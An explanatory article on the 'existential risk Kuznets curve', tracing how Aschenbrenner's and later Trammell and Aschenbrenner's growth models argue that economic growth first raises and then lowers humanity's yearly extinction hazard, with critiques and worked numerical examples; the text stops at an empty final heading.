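# The existential risk Kuznets curve: does economic growth first raise and then lower the risk of human extinction?

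## What is the existential risk Kuznets curve, and where did the idea come from?

The existential risk Kuznets curve is the hypothesis that economic growth first raises and then lowers the yearly risk of humanity causing a civilisation-ending catastrophe. The risk would rise as people invent and spread dangerous technologies, and would then fall as they become rich enough to pay for safety. Plotted over time, it would form an upside-down U. Aschenbrenner derived the curve from a model of economic growth and named it in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019). He later rebuilt the argument with the economist Philip Trammell.

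Aschenbrenner argued that faster economic growth could make human survival more likely. Nuclear winter, engineered pandemics and catastrophic climate change all became possible during the past century, as the world became many times richer. If technology creates the danger, more growth would seem to increase it, and anyone who cared chiefly about human survival would have reason to stop growth. Aschenbrenner's case for nearly the opposite conclusion depends on how risk adds up over time and on what people choose to buy as they get richer.

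### How risk adds up

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. This would include a war that sent everyone back to the Stone Age for good, but not a lasting world dictatorship, unless it made life so miserable that it was worth roughly nothing.

The hazard rate, written δ, is the probability per year that such a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the area under the hazard rate over all future time. The probability of survival follows from it:

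probability of survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

Economists who study catastrophe often use a hazard rate of 0.1% a year as a benchmark, and Aschenbrenner adopted it for the present day, though nobody has measured the true value. If that rate stayed constant, the cumulative hazard over 1,000 years would be 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so humanity's chance of surviving that long would be e^(−1), or about 37%. Its chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about one in 22,000. At any constant hazard rate above zero, the chance of surviving forever is zero.

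Humanity can survive for ever if the hazard rate falls fast enough. If the rate starts at 0.1% a year and shrinks by 1% of itself each year, cumulative risk over all time is about 0.1, and humanity has a 90% chance of never destroying itself. If the rate declines only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years elapsed, cumulative risk is still infinite and the probability of survival is still zero, even though each century is safer than the last. Survival here means only that humanity never destroys itself. Both authors leave out asteroids and other natural threats, for which they cite an estimated upper limit of one in 870,000 a year.

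This is why standing still at a risky level of technology is not safe in such a model. The hazard rate stays constant, so the cumulative risk keeps growing. Going backwards helps little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might well drop, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisations of the twentieth century again.

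Readers of the first draft soon contested the point. In the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), the post in which Aschenbrenner announced the draft, riceissa suggested that the hazard rate would fall close to zero if growth halted, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Trammell guessed that if the present risk is 1% a century, most of it probably comes from existing sources such as nuclear stockpiles and climate instability, so a halt might reduce it only to 0.8%. At that rate a catastrophe still happens eventually, after 12,500 years on average. Another commenter, Alex HT, made a more important point, which was that safety work could continue while consumption stood still, and the hazard rate could then decline to zero. The argument that a halt leads to eventual catastrophe therefore applies only if safety work stops too. Whether people would keep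 improving safety in a stagnant economy is a separate question.

### Why safety is a luxury

Aschenbrenner turned to the economics of health to explain why the hazard rate should ever come down. Economists call a good a luxury if people spend a growing share of their budget on it as they get richer, and Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, argued that staying alive is a luxury in this sense. A rich person who already owns two cars gains little from a third, but an extra year in which to enjoy everything else remains just as appealing.

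The formal version uses a standard utility function, which economists call isoelastic, with a constant added:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is a person's consumption, u(c) is the welfare that person gets from a year of life, and being dead counts as zero. The parameter γ (gamma), the curvature of utility, sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ equals 1, a logarithm replaces the fraction, and each extra 1% of consumption adds the same amount of welfare at every income. When γ is above 1, each extra 1% adds less and less, and utility approaches a ceiling, ū. In most of economics the constant ū makes no difference, because it cancels out when people compare one bundle of goods with another. It matters here because people are comparing life with death, so the whole level of utility counts.

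A worked example shows the size of the effect. Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5 and supposed that a year of life is now worth four times a year's consumption, for instance $80,000 to someone who consumes $20,000 a year. If today's consumption is counted as 1, these choices imply ū = 6. Suppose consumption then quadruples.

| | Today | After consumption quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly consumption | $20,000 | $80,000 |
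| Utility of a year of life | 4 | 5 |
| Utility added by a further 1% of consumption | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Value of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption | 4 | 10 |
| Value of a year of life in dollars | $80,000 | $800,000 |

A further 1% of consumption now adds half as much utility as before, while being alive is worth somewhat more. This person would once have given up about 4% of the year's consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing the whole year, and would now give up about 9%. The general formula for the multiple in the fourth row is ūc^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ), which grows without limit as consumption rises if γ is above 1. If γ is below 1 and ū is zero, the multiple is constant, so getting richer doesn't make the person more cautious.

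Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, applied the same reasoning to technologies that can kill. The paper's 2013 draft opens with a model Jones named after Russian roulette, in which each generation chooses whether to do research or stop. Research usually raises consumption by some percentage, but it has a small probability of killing everyone alive. It is worth the risk only if the percentage gain exceeds the odds of disaster multiplied by the value of life relative to consumption. With the numbers above and a gain of 2%, today's generation would accept up to about a 0.5% risk of disaster, while its richer successors would accept only 0.2%. If γ is 1 or above, some generation is eventually rich enough to choose to stop. Jones then added a second kind of research, which saves lives, and in that version consumption growth slows but doesn't end. In *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, on his site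 For Our Posterity, Aschenbrenner calls safety "a luxury good" and names *Life and Growth* as the basis for his own work on existential risk.

None of this requires people to care about the distant future. In the models, a single decision-maker, or planner, divides resources between consumption and safety to maximise welfare, giving less weight to later welfare. The discount rate, ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which that weight falls. Aschenbrenner used 2%, near the low end of the 1.5% to 5% range of estimates he cites. At 2%, welfare a century away has about 14% of the weight of welfare today, and welfare a thousand years away has about two billionths. A planner this impatient spends less on safety at every income than a patient one would, but the spending still rises with income because the planner's own near future becomes more valuable.

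Health spending fits the mechanism. Hall and Jones report that Americans devoted 5.2% of their resources to health care in 1950 and 15.4% in 2000, and that the share has risen in almost every advanced country, under very different systems of paying for it. For γ, Aschenbrenner points to studies of asset prices, labour supply and saving, most of which put it above 1. Those studies cover ordinary differences in income, but the curve extends their result to societies many times richer than any that has existed. The gap between health care and existential risk seems wider to me, because a patient who pays for treatment gets the benefit, whereas a country that pays to prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war shares the benefit with the whole world. People may still be willing to pay a lot for safety, though what governments spend on it can be very different. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce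 A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the figure of about $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head.

### The name, and the curve it borrows from

Simon Kuznets proposed in 1955 that income inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. In the early 1990s, Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger described a similar pattern for some air pollutants, which became known as the "environmental Kuznets curve." In Nancy Stokey's 1998 theoretical model of this curve, poor societies accept more pollution in exchange for more goods. If γ is above 1, they eventually become rich enough to value a cleaner environment over more goods, and pollution falls. Aschenbrenner gave extinction risk the role that pollution has in Stokey's model, and took the similarity between the two results as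 support for his own.

The resemblance can support the logic, but the data on pollution are much less consistent. Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues (2025) studied about 190 countries from 1989 to 2022 and found that carbon dioxide emissions rise with income per head up to roughly $25,000 and then fall. *Beyond the Inverted U-Shape* (2026), a study of 69 countries from 1971 to 2014, finds no inverted U for carbon dioxide in any income group. Its results point to an N, in which emissions rise, fall and rise again, and it attributes the inverted U to the simpler equation that researchers usually fit. Leal and Marques (2022), in *The evolution of the environmental Kuznets curve hypothesis assessment*, surveyed more than 200 articles and also found that estimates depend on the form of the equation. The choice of pollutant matters too. According to the summary of earlier meta-analyses in *Beyond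 Income* (2026), estimated turning points differ by orders of magnitude, and one large analysis found no robust evidence of a curve for greenhouse gases.

The environmental curve is least secure for greenhouse gases, which resemble existential risk more closely than local smog does because they do damage worldwide, whoever emits them. Researchers can compare emissions across 190 countries, but they can't run an equivalent test on extinction because there is only one human civilisation. Aschenbrenner also warned that his curve takes hundreds or even thousands of years to unfold. An observer who looked only at the few centuries around the present would see risk going up.

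### The time of perils

The idea that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period is older than the economic research on it. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period a "time of perils". The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that if humanity acted wisely over the next few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous period, and people could then spread to other planets.

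According to the survival formula, a high hazard rate today is compatible with a very long future only if the danger is temporary. That is a reason to hope for a time of perils, but it isn't evidence that we are in one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people mostly assert the time of perils hypothesis without defending it. The Kuznets curve is an attempt to defend it, by proposing that rising wealth can make the danger pass even if nobody becomes wiser or leaves the planet. It also gives people who care about the far future a reason to work on safety now, while the danger is high and few resources go to reducing it.

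### The versions of the paper

Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, wrote the first draft as a summer research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supervised by Trammell. The draft is dated 2 September 2019, and the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted its abstract that month in *Existential risk and growth* (2019) on Marginal Revolution. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute issued it as a working paper, *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020). In 2024 the institute replaced it with a new paper that has almost the same title but uses a different, simpler model. An early abstract lists Aschenbrenner first (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024), but the text of 7 December 2024 lists Trammell first. On 23 December 2025 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published a further revision, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), on what rate of technological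 growth would minimize cumulative risk.

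## How does Aschenbrenner's original model make risk rise and then fall?

Safety spending may not keep up with the dangers of a growing economy, even if rich people want more safety. In his 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner modeled two sectors that compete for the same supply of people. One makes the things people consume, which create danger as a side effect. The other makes safety goods, such as pollution control, arms treaties and the equipment that keeps an engineered virus inside a laboratory.

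### Four kinds of work

Each sector employs workers, who produce its output, and scientists, who produce its ideas. Output depends on the number of workers and on the stock of ideas they can use:

C = A^α × (consumption workers)

H = B^α × (safety workers)

C is total consumption and H is total safety output, while A and B are the two sectors' stocks of ideas. The exponent α sets how strongly ideas raise a worker's productivity. Scientists add to each stock according to a rule that Aschenbrenner took from an earlier growth model by Jones:

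new ideas per year = (scientists)^λ × (existing ideas)^φ

The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is below 1, scientists partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the flow of new ideas. The exponent φ is always below 1, so a fixed number of scientists produces slower and slower percentage growth as the stock of ideas gets larger. Steady growth therefore needs ever more scientists, and in the long run only a growing population can supply them. If the population grows at a rate n and the share of people in each job stays fixed, output per person eventually grows at a rate of αλn/(1 − φ).

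The ratio αλ/(1 − φ) measures how much growth in ideas an economy gets from growth in population. Aschenbrenner cites Jones and Paul Romer's range of 1/2 to 2 for this ratio, so population growth of 1% a year would raise output per person by 0.5% to 2% a year.

### The scale effect

The hazard rate links the two sectors:

δ = (constant) × C^ε × H^(−β)

An extra 1% of consumption raises the hazard rate by about ε%, and an extra 1% of safety output lowers it by about β%. Both quantities are totals rather than per-person amounts, because the climate, for example, depends on all the carbon people emit, however many people share the benefit. If both sectors grow by 1%, the hazard rate changes by about (ε − β)%, a difference called the scale effect. Earlier economists who studied catastrophes, such as Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, in effect set it to zero by assuming that a constant fraction of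 consumption is always enough to avert a given disaster.

Aschenbrenner's illustrative values are ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3. With these values, doubling the output of both sectors raises the hazard rate by 7%. To offset a doubling of consumption, safety output would have to rise to about two and a half times its original level.

Suppose a society always devotes the same share of its workers and scientists to safety. With these exponents and 1% growth in both population and output per person, its hazard rate grows by 0.2% a year, doubling about every 350 years. Because the hazard rate never stops rising, the probability of survival is zero. If ε were below β, the same fixed share would make the hazard rate fall exponentially toward zero.

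When a planner can change the share, the outcome depends on the exponents and on γ, which sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

| | Fixed share for safety | Planner with γ of 1 or less | Planner with γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Hazard falls; survival possible | Hazard falls; survival possible | Hazard falls; survival possible |
| ε moderately above β | Hazard grows without limit; survival impossible | Hazard does not fall fast enough; survival impossible | Hazard rises, then falls; survival possible |
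| ε far above β | Survival impossible | Survival impossible | Survival impossible |

When ε is below β, the planner may move people out of safety work, because the danger shrinks faster than the value of life grows. The Kuznets curve appears only when ε is moderately above β and γ is above 1.

### How the planner bends the curve

The planner splits workers between the sectors by comparing what one more person would achieve in each. Let x be the hazard rate multiplied by the value of humanity's discounted future, measured in years of present consumption. The rule is:

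safety workers ÷ consumption workers = βx / (1 − εx)

The numerator reflects the danger that safety work removes. The denominator reflects the benefit of consumption minus the danger it adds.

In the calibration, a year of life today is worth four years' consumption. With a 2% discount rate and a 0.1% hazard rate, and leaving aside future growth in utility, the future is worth about 4 ÷ 0.021, or 190 years' consumption. That makes x about 0.19, and the planner assigns roughly 6% of workers to safety. If consumption per person quadruples, a year of life becomes worth ten years' consumption, and at the same hazard rate the share of workers in safety rises to 15%.

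At first, too few people move into safety work to offset the scale effect, so the hazard rate keeps rising. As society gets richer, it moves people into safety work faster, and the hazard rate begins to fall. In the very long run, almost everyone works on safety and x approaches 1/ε, the point beyond which extra consumption would do more harm than good. The hazard rate then has to fall as fast as the value of life rises, which is γ − 1 times the growth rate of consumption per person.

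Consumption still grows. In the comments on his announcement post, Aschenbrenner explained that the share of scientists working on consumption shrinks but their number increases with the population, so consumption technology improves quickly enough to make up for the departing workers.

The eventual decline in risk is exponential, but it can be very slow. With Aschenbrenner's exponents, γ = 1.5 and 1% population growth, his formula implies that the hazard rate eventually halves about every 250 years if αλ/(1 − φ) is 2, or about every 2,500 years if it is 1/2. If the hazard rate starts at 0.1% and declines at the faster pace, humanity has about a 70% chance of survival. At the slower pace, the chance is under 3%.

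### When catastrophe is certain

Even a planner who puts nearly everyone into safety work can fail. Suppose consumption per person stands still. Population growth still enlarges the whole economy, which raises the hazard rate by (ε − β)n a year. Better safety technology lowers it by at most β × αλn/(1 − φ). The population growth rate n cancels from the comparison, and catastrophe is certain if

(ε − β)/β > αλ/(1 − φ)

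The left side is the scale effect relative to the power of safety, and the right side is the growth in ideas that a growing population can deliver. With ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, the left side is one third, which is below the cited range of 1/2 to 2 for the right side, so survival is possible.

If the right side is 1/2 and β stays at 0.3, however, any ε above 0.45 makes catastrophe certain. If the right side is 2, ε can go as high as 0.9. Aschenbrenner thought 1/2 might be more realistic, because Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had found sharply diminishing returns to research in many industries. He called the case where catastrophe is certain "surprisingly possible". In that case, cutting consumption year after year could limit the danger for a time, but life would eventually become so miserable that people would prefer extinction.

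Aschenbrenner still focused on the middle case, partly because he considered it more likely and partly because no one can change the long-run outcome in the hopeless case. The second reason helps someone decide what to work on, but it isn't evidence about which case is real. A commenter on the announcement post asked whether a doomed civilisation might still last tens of millions of years, which would make prolonging it very valuable. Aschenbrenner replied that worlds where humanity survives are dramatically more valuable, but that he wanted to think more about long futures that end in catastrophe.

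### The evidence for ε and β

Nobody has measured either exponent. Aschenbrenner argued from broad trends. Over the past century world output grew manyfold, and so, arguably, did the danger from technology. If the share of output spent on safety did not fall over that time, his hazard equation implies that ε is greater than β. He could find no good data on safety spending, but he thought it had been close to nothing a century or two ago, so the share had probably risen.

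This is weak support because the inference works only if the hazard equation is correct, and the equation fits the history badly. When safety output is close to zero, H^(−β) becomes enormous, so the equation implies that the nineteenth century was extremely dangerous unless consumption was negligible too. The more natural explanation is that people did little about nuclear winter because there were no nuclear weapons. The equation leaves this out because it uses the same pair of exponents for all of history.

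Better data may be unobtainable. In *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, Alex Holness-Tofts noted that an estimate would need historical figures for the size of each sector and the likelihood of a man-made catastrophe. He thought the figures for safety would be very hard to get and those for catastrophe "close to impossible".

### The simulation

To see what happens between now and the distant future, Aschenbrenner simulated the middle case. He set ε at 0.4, β at 0.3, γ at 1.5, the discount rate at 2% and population growth at 1% a year. He chose the other parameters so that one year of the simulation would resemble the present, with consumption per person growing at about 1%, around 95% of workers in the consumption sector and a hazard rate of about 0.1%.

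In the 2019 draft, the hazard rate starts low, keeps rising for centuries after today, and then declines. Workers move into safety first, and scientists follow. Humanity's long-run probability of survival, given that it has survived until today, is 19.3%. This is a cumulative risk of about 1.6, equal to roughly 1,600 years at today's hazard rate.

The 19.3% probability of survival is not a forecast, since Aschenbrenner says the exercise is not a formal calibration. He notes that a different present-day hazard rate would rescale the curve. The probability of survival would be about 44% if the whole curve were half as high and under 4% if it were twice as high. He reports that other parameter values produce a similar shape, which matters more to his argument than the exact percentage.

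He then raised population growth from 1% to 2% for 30 years around the present. In the 2019 draft, this increases the chance of long-run survival from 19.3% to 20.8%. The hazard rate climbs faster at first, and even hundreds of years later an observer would conclude that faster growth had made the world more dangerous. But the larger population produces more ideas, so people become rich and move into safety work sooner. The hazard rate therefore starts falling earlier, and cumulative risk is lower.

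The gain depends on the economy staying permanently larger. Aschenbrenner also simulated a boom followed by an equal bust, with 2% population growth for 40 years and then none for 40 years. Population and the value people place on life end up where they would have been anyway, but the extra danger during the boom lowers the chance of long-run survival by about 0.17 percentage points in the 2019 draft. A slump followed by a full recovery slightly raises that chance.

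Both experiments change the number of people, although Aschenbrenner expected similar results from more research effort, better education or easier trade. They also speed up both kinds of research together, so they don't test what would happen if dangerous technology sped up and safety research didn't.

The abstract of the 2020 working paper repeats the main qualitative results: risk follows an inverted U, faster growth is beneficial, and even short-term stagnation is harmful. It omits the survival figures and the 2019 abstract's closing warning that catastrophe may be unavoidable if the scale effect is large and returns to research diminish rapidly.

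### Growth compared with patience

Growth is not the only way to make the planner more cautious. Lowering the discount rate also raises the value of the future, and Aschenbrenner compared the two in the 2019 draft. For people who are already fairly well off, doubling consumption increases concern for safety as much as the following cuts in a 2% discount rate:

| γ | Discount rate with the same effect as doubling consumption |
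|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.87% |
| 1.5 | 1.41% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.25% |

If γ is only slightly above 1, a very small increase in patience does as much for safety as doubling everyone's income. The case for growth as a route to safety is therefore much stronger when γ is high, although any value above 1 produces the curve in the middle case.

### Which results survive criticism

Holness-Tofts and Ben Snodin wrote a three-part series on the model with input from Trammell. They thought the model should move an undecided reader only a little towards its main conclusions, because equally reasonable assumptions could overturn them.

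They were most worried about the fixed exponents. Today's safety technologies may be weak compared with future ones, so ε could be far above β now and below it later. Someone who measured both exponents perfectly today would then wrongly conclude that humanity was doomed. Society could also lower ε deliberately by switching to less dangerous goods. In the model, every unit of consumption carries the same danger, so a planner can make people safer by making them poorer but can't replace a risky product with a harmless one. These possibilities make the supposedly hopeless case look less hopeless. They also mean that the importance of the scale effect may result from the equation Aschenbrenner chose.

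They were less troubled by his decision to tie risk to output. They argued that an idea in a research paper harms nobody until someone builds something with it, and that a civilisation could know how to make nuclear weapons without making any. They also argued that fast growth alone isn't dangerous. For example, electricity spending could rise tenfold without adding risk if 20% of the extra money went to fossil fuels and 80% to capturing all the resulting carbon. The first argument is weaker for a technology that can cause a catastrophe as soon as one person makes it work, a possibility Holness-Tofts acknowledged. According to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology growth, not consumption.

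The assumption of endless population growth is also doubtful, since forecasters expect growth to slow sharply this century. Trammell worked out a variant in which population is fixed and productivity improves by itself. In this variant, catastrophe is no longer certain when ε is far above β, provided γ is not too small. This is because total consumption no longer has to keep up with a growing population, while safety output can keep increasing. Snodin described the result as provisional because the group was still checking possible errors in Aschenbrenner's draft.

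The variant works because it also replaces the source of growth. In a comment on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad guessed, without checking, that removing population growth from Aschenbrenner's model would leave its long-run behaviour much the same. The equations suggest otherwise. With a constant number of safety scientists, ideas still accumulate, but their percentage growth rate keeps falling. If consumption is also constant, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t^k, where t is time and k = αβ/(1 − φ). Cumulative risk is finite only if k is above 1. With β = 0.3 and λ = 1, the cited range gives k between 0.15 and 0.6, so survival is impossible even in the middle case. The optimistic result therefore needs either a population that grows forever or another source of lasting growth. Holness-Tofts suggested that machine labour might replace additional people.

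Snodin and Holness-Tofts considered four conclusions robust. Richer people have reason to devote more to protecting their future. Adjusting safety spending as circumstances change, rather than keeping its share fixed, can matter a great deal. A simple model can produce a time of perils without many special claims about future inventions. Finally, if growth is inevitable and either always raises risk or always lowers it, but nobody knows which, people might as well speed it up, because they are doomed anyway if it always raises risk. This last argument assumes a pattern other than the Kuznets curve, along which growth first raises the hazard rate and later lowers it.

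## What did the rewrite with Trammell change?

According to a summary of his paper, Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's model the best argument for a time of perils, but he isn't persuaded because it ties risk to consumption instead of technology. An engineered virus could kill everyone in a world that consumed very little. If consumption isn't the source of the risk, moving workers out of producing consumer goods wouldn't necessarily reduce it.

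Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high level of existential risk makes reducing it less valuable. If the risk is equally high in every century, removing all of this century's risk gains humanity only one extra century on average, because the same danger returns in the next. Reducing risk now has enormous value only if the danger later falls, as it does on a Kuznets curve.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply to the criticism directly only in a footnote to the 2024 paper, where they write that they believe the new model is robust to it. The argument for this has to come from the model itself, which drops the two sectors and starts from technology alone.

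### Risk from having a technology

Let A now stand for the overall level of technology, which includes protective inventions such as vaccines as well as dangerous ones. In the simplest version, the hazard rate depends on A and nothing else. This is state risk, the risk that comes from having a given level of technology for as long as people have it. Each level adds to cumulative risk in proportion to the time the world spends there:

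risk added at a level = (hazard rate at that level) × (years spent there)

Twenty years at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year add 0.02 to cumulative risk. If technology moves through the same levels twice as fast, those levels take ten years and add only 0.01. Later levels add no more risk than before, because the world still passes through them at the old speed, only earlier. The hazard rate may still climb sooner, as in Aschenbrenner's simulation of faster growth.

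If cumulative risk is finite, any such acceleration lowers it. If it is infinite, a temporary acceleration removes only a finite amount, so catastrophe remains certain. A permanent acceleration can make cumulative risk finite. For example, if the hazard rate is inversely proportional to A and A grows in proportion to time, the hazard rate falls as 1/t, too slowly to make cumulative risk finite. If A instead grows with the square of time, the hazard rate falls as 1/t², and humanity has a chance of surviving.

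All this concerns whether a catastrophe ever happens, not when. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in their January 2025 slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology. Someone who cares mostly about the next few decades may want to delay a rise in the hazard rate, even if the delay makes eventual survival less likely.

This version gives no reason to expect advanced technology to be safe. Anyone who thinks technology has made the world more dangerous so far, but still wants to speed it up, would be relying on what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

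### A planner who can pay for safety

The next version supplies a reason by adding a planner. Technology sets the most that people could consume, and the planner lets them consume a share x of it. They give up the rest, either by paying for safety measures such as pandemic detection or by banning dangerous ways of producing things. The hazard rate is:

δ = (constant) × A^a × x^b

Technology grows at a fixed percentage rate. The exponent a is positive, so better technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. The exponent b is greater than 1, so the first sacrifices of consumption reduce the hazard rate the most. Because b is also greater than a, society can always lower the hazard rate by keeping consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety.

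In the paper's example, a is 1, b is 2, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 2% and technology grows by 2% a year. Year 0 is 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 is the present. The hazard rate today is about 0.1%, and a year of life is worth about four years' consumption, as in the original model.

With these numbers, the planner sacrifices nothing today. The discounted future is worth about 210 years of present consumption. Giving up 1% of consumption would reduce the hazard rate by 2%, from 0.1% to 0.098%, and that reduction is worth a little under 0.5% of a year's consumption. By year 100, the hazard rate has reached about 0.18% and the future is worth about 280 years' consumption. The same sacrifice is then worth 1% of a year's consumption, equal to the amount given up. From then on, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption.

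| | Before year 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible consumption kept (x) | 100% | Falls 1.2% a year |
| Consumption | Grows 2% a year | Grows 0.8% a year |
| Hazard rate | Rises 2% a year | Falls 0.4% a year |

Humanity's chance of survival from today onward is about 65%, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43. Less than a tenth of that risk comes in the 25 years before the peak. Most of it comes during the long decline afterward, because the hazard rate shrinks by only 0.4% a year and takes about 170 years to halve.

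Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the parameters to make the graph clear, including by putting the peak near year 100, so the example doesn't predict that risk will peak around 2049. The 65% comes from a different model with different parameters than the 2019 draft's 19.3%, not from new evidence about the world, so the higher figure isn't a real improvement.

#### Why γ must exceed 1

Once safety spending has begun, the planner weighs the utility of 1% more consumption against the expected loss from the risk it adds. That loss depends on the hazard rate times the value of the future.

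If γ is above 1, the ceiling on utility also limits the value of the future. The gain from a further 1% of consumption keeps shrinking, so the hazard rate has to shrink with it. Because consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate falls exponentially and cumulative risk stays finite at any discount rate.

If γ equals 1, the gain from consumption stays constant while the value of the future rises steadily. The hazard rate then falls only as 1/t, and catastrophe is certain. If γ is below 1, the gain from consumption and the value of the future eventually grow at the same rate, so the hazard rate settles at a constant level above zero. In this case, acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy, because a society that stagnated at a low and fairly safe level of technology might last a very long time before catastrophe, while a growing one could soon reach the higher constant hazard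 rate.

#### What a ten-year leap achieves

Suppose all technology jumped ahead by ten years today, which at 2% growth means a 22% increase in A. The world would skip a decade with a hazard rate of 0.1% or slightly more. That would reduce cumulative risk by about 0.011 and raise the 65% chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Reducing the hazard rate by about 2.6% of its value at every future date would have the same effect.

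In general, a planner who expects faster growth has another reason to be careful, because a richer future is worth more protection. This has no effect in the example because the skipped decade comes before safety spending begins. The whole gain comes from spending less time in danger. The planner still matters, because later caution keeps cumulative risk finite.

One of the model's less realistic features is that the hazard rate rises only while society spends nothing on safety, when in fact people already spend something. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that this is easy to fix. If the very first spending on safety is extremely effective, safety spending and risk can rise together for a while, and the long-run decline in risk is unchanged.

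The assumption about growth is harder to repair. If technology grew only in proportion to t^k, survival would require

k > (b + γ − 1) / ((b − a)(γ − 1))

In the example, the right side is 5, so technology would have to grow faster than the fifth power of time. The original model needed an ever-growing population to keep technology growing. The rewrite assumes technology grows at a constant percentage rate without explaining why, so a world that slowly ran out of researchers or ideas could still be doomed.

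#### Is this an answer to Thorstad?

It is a partial one. Technology now raises the hazard rate directly, which the original formula didn't allow. But consumption C equals A × x, so the new formula can also be written as:

δ = (constant) × C^b / A^(b−a)

Because b is greater than a, better technology makes the world safer at any given level of consumption. A society with very dangerous technology can always protect itself by consuming a small enough share of what it could produce. In that respect the rewrite still resembles the model Thorstad criticised.

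The interpretation has improved, though, because x can represent a ban or a detection system, so consumer goods no longer have to be what kills people. The model requires only that giving up consumption can provide enough protection against whatever does. Whether it can is disputed for a pathogen that a small group could make with cheap equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that if b were no greater than a, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero, and the speed of growth would make no difference. These consequences don't make the case any less likely, and the same was true of the hopeless case in the original model.

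### Risk from inventing a technology

So far the danger has come from technologies that already exist. Bostrom described the danger of finding new ones by comparing technological development to drawing balls from an urn, some of which may be black, meaning that they destroy the civilisation that draws them. In November 2019, riceissa used the urn to question Aschenbrenner's conclusion in the comments on the announcement post. With faster growth, we seem only to draw the same balls sooner, with the same total chance of a black one.

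The rewrite calls this transition risk, the risk that comes from the act of developing or introducing new technology. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, credits the underlying distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book, in which "step risk" is the counterpart of state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of development, meaning the amount by which A rises in a year, to the hazard formula:

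δ = (constant) × A^a × (speed)^ζ × x^b

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much more dangerous each year becomes when development speeds up. Leaving the planner aside, the effect of doubling the speed over some range of technology is as follows:

| ζ | Hazard rate | Time spent in the range | Total risk from the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Halved | Halved |
| 0.5 | Up 41% | Halved | Down 29% |
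| 1 | Doubled | Halved | Unchanged |
| 2 | Quadrupled | Halved | Doubled |

Acceleration therefore lowers risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. If ζ is 1, riceissa's objection is correct, and Jones's Russian roulette model also assumes this value. ζ is above 1 if dangerous experiments are worse when they happen together, for instance because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next.

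#### How the planner changes the threshold

A planner who is already giving up consumption for safety gives up more when development speeds up, because the same sacrifice now removes more danger. If a is 0 and ζ is 1 in the earlier example, all the risk comes from development, and the baseline curve keeps the same shape. If development briefly doubles in speed after safety spending has begun, the planner cuts consumption by about 24%, and the hazard rate rises by 15% instead of doubling. The world also passes through that range of technology in half the time, so the total risk from it falls by about 43%.

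For a brief acceleration at this stage, the threshold for ζ rises from 1 to

1 + b/(γ − 1)

which is 5 in the example. The threshold comes down as γ goes up, reaching 3 when γ is 2. This is odd at first sight, since a high γ is what makes rich societies cautious. But it also makes each further cut in consumption more painful, so the planner responds less to a sudden increase in danger.

Much of this improvement depends on the formula's assumption that one sacrifice reduces the danger from every experiment under way at the time. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works roughly like this, because one system can detect a leak from any laboratory, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. If two experiments need separate precautions, running them at the same time saves nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates the savings and say they don't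 mean it as a thorough study of transition risk.

The threshold stays at 1 until safety spending begins, because a brief acceleration before then doesn't lead the planner to start. In the paper's example, spending begins 25 years from now, so the higher threshold wouldn't apply to an acceleration today. Real societies already take some precautions and might respond as the planner does once spending has begun, but the example doesn't show whether they would.

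#### Why stopping is different from slowing down

If all risk comes from development, a complete halt is the safest course, because the hazard rate falls to zero and the world never faces the dangers of later technologies. Slower development lacks this advantage because the world still reaches every level of development eventually. It can even be more dangerous than fast development if people take fewer precautions at each level and spend longer there. We therefore can't infer that slowing down would help from evidence that stopping would be safe.

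Once existing technology poses any risk too, a halt is no longer safe unless safety work continues.

### How fast is safest?

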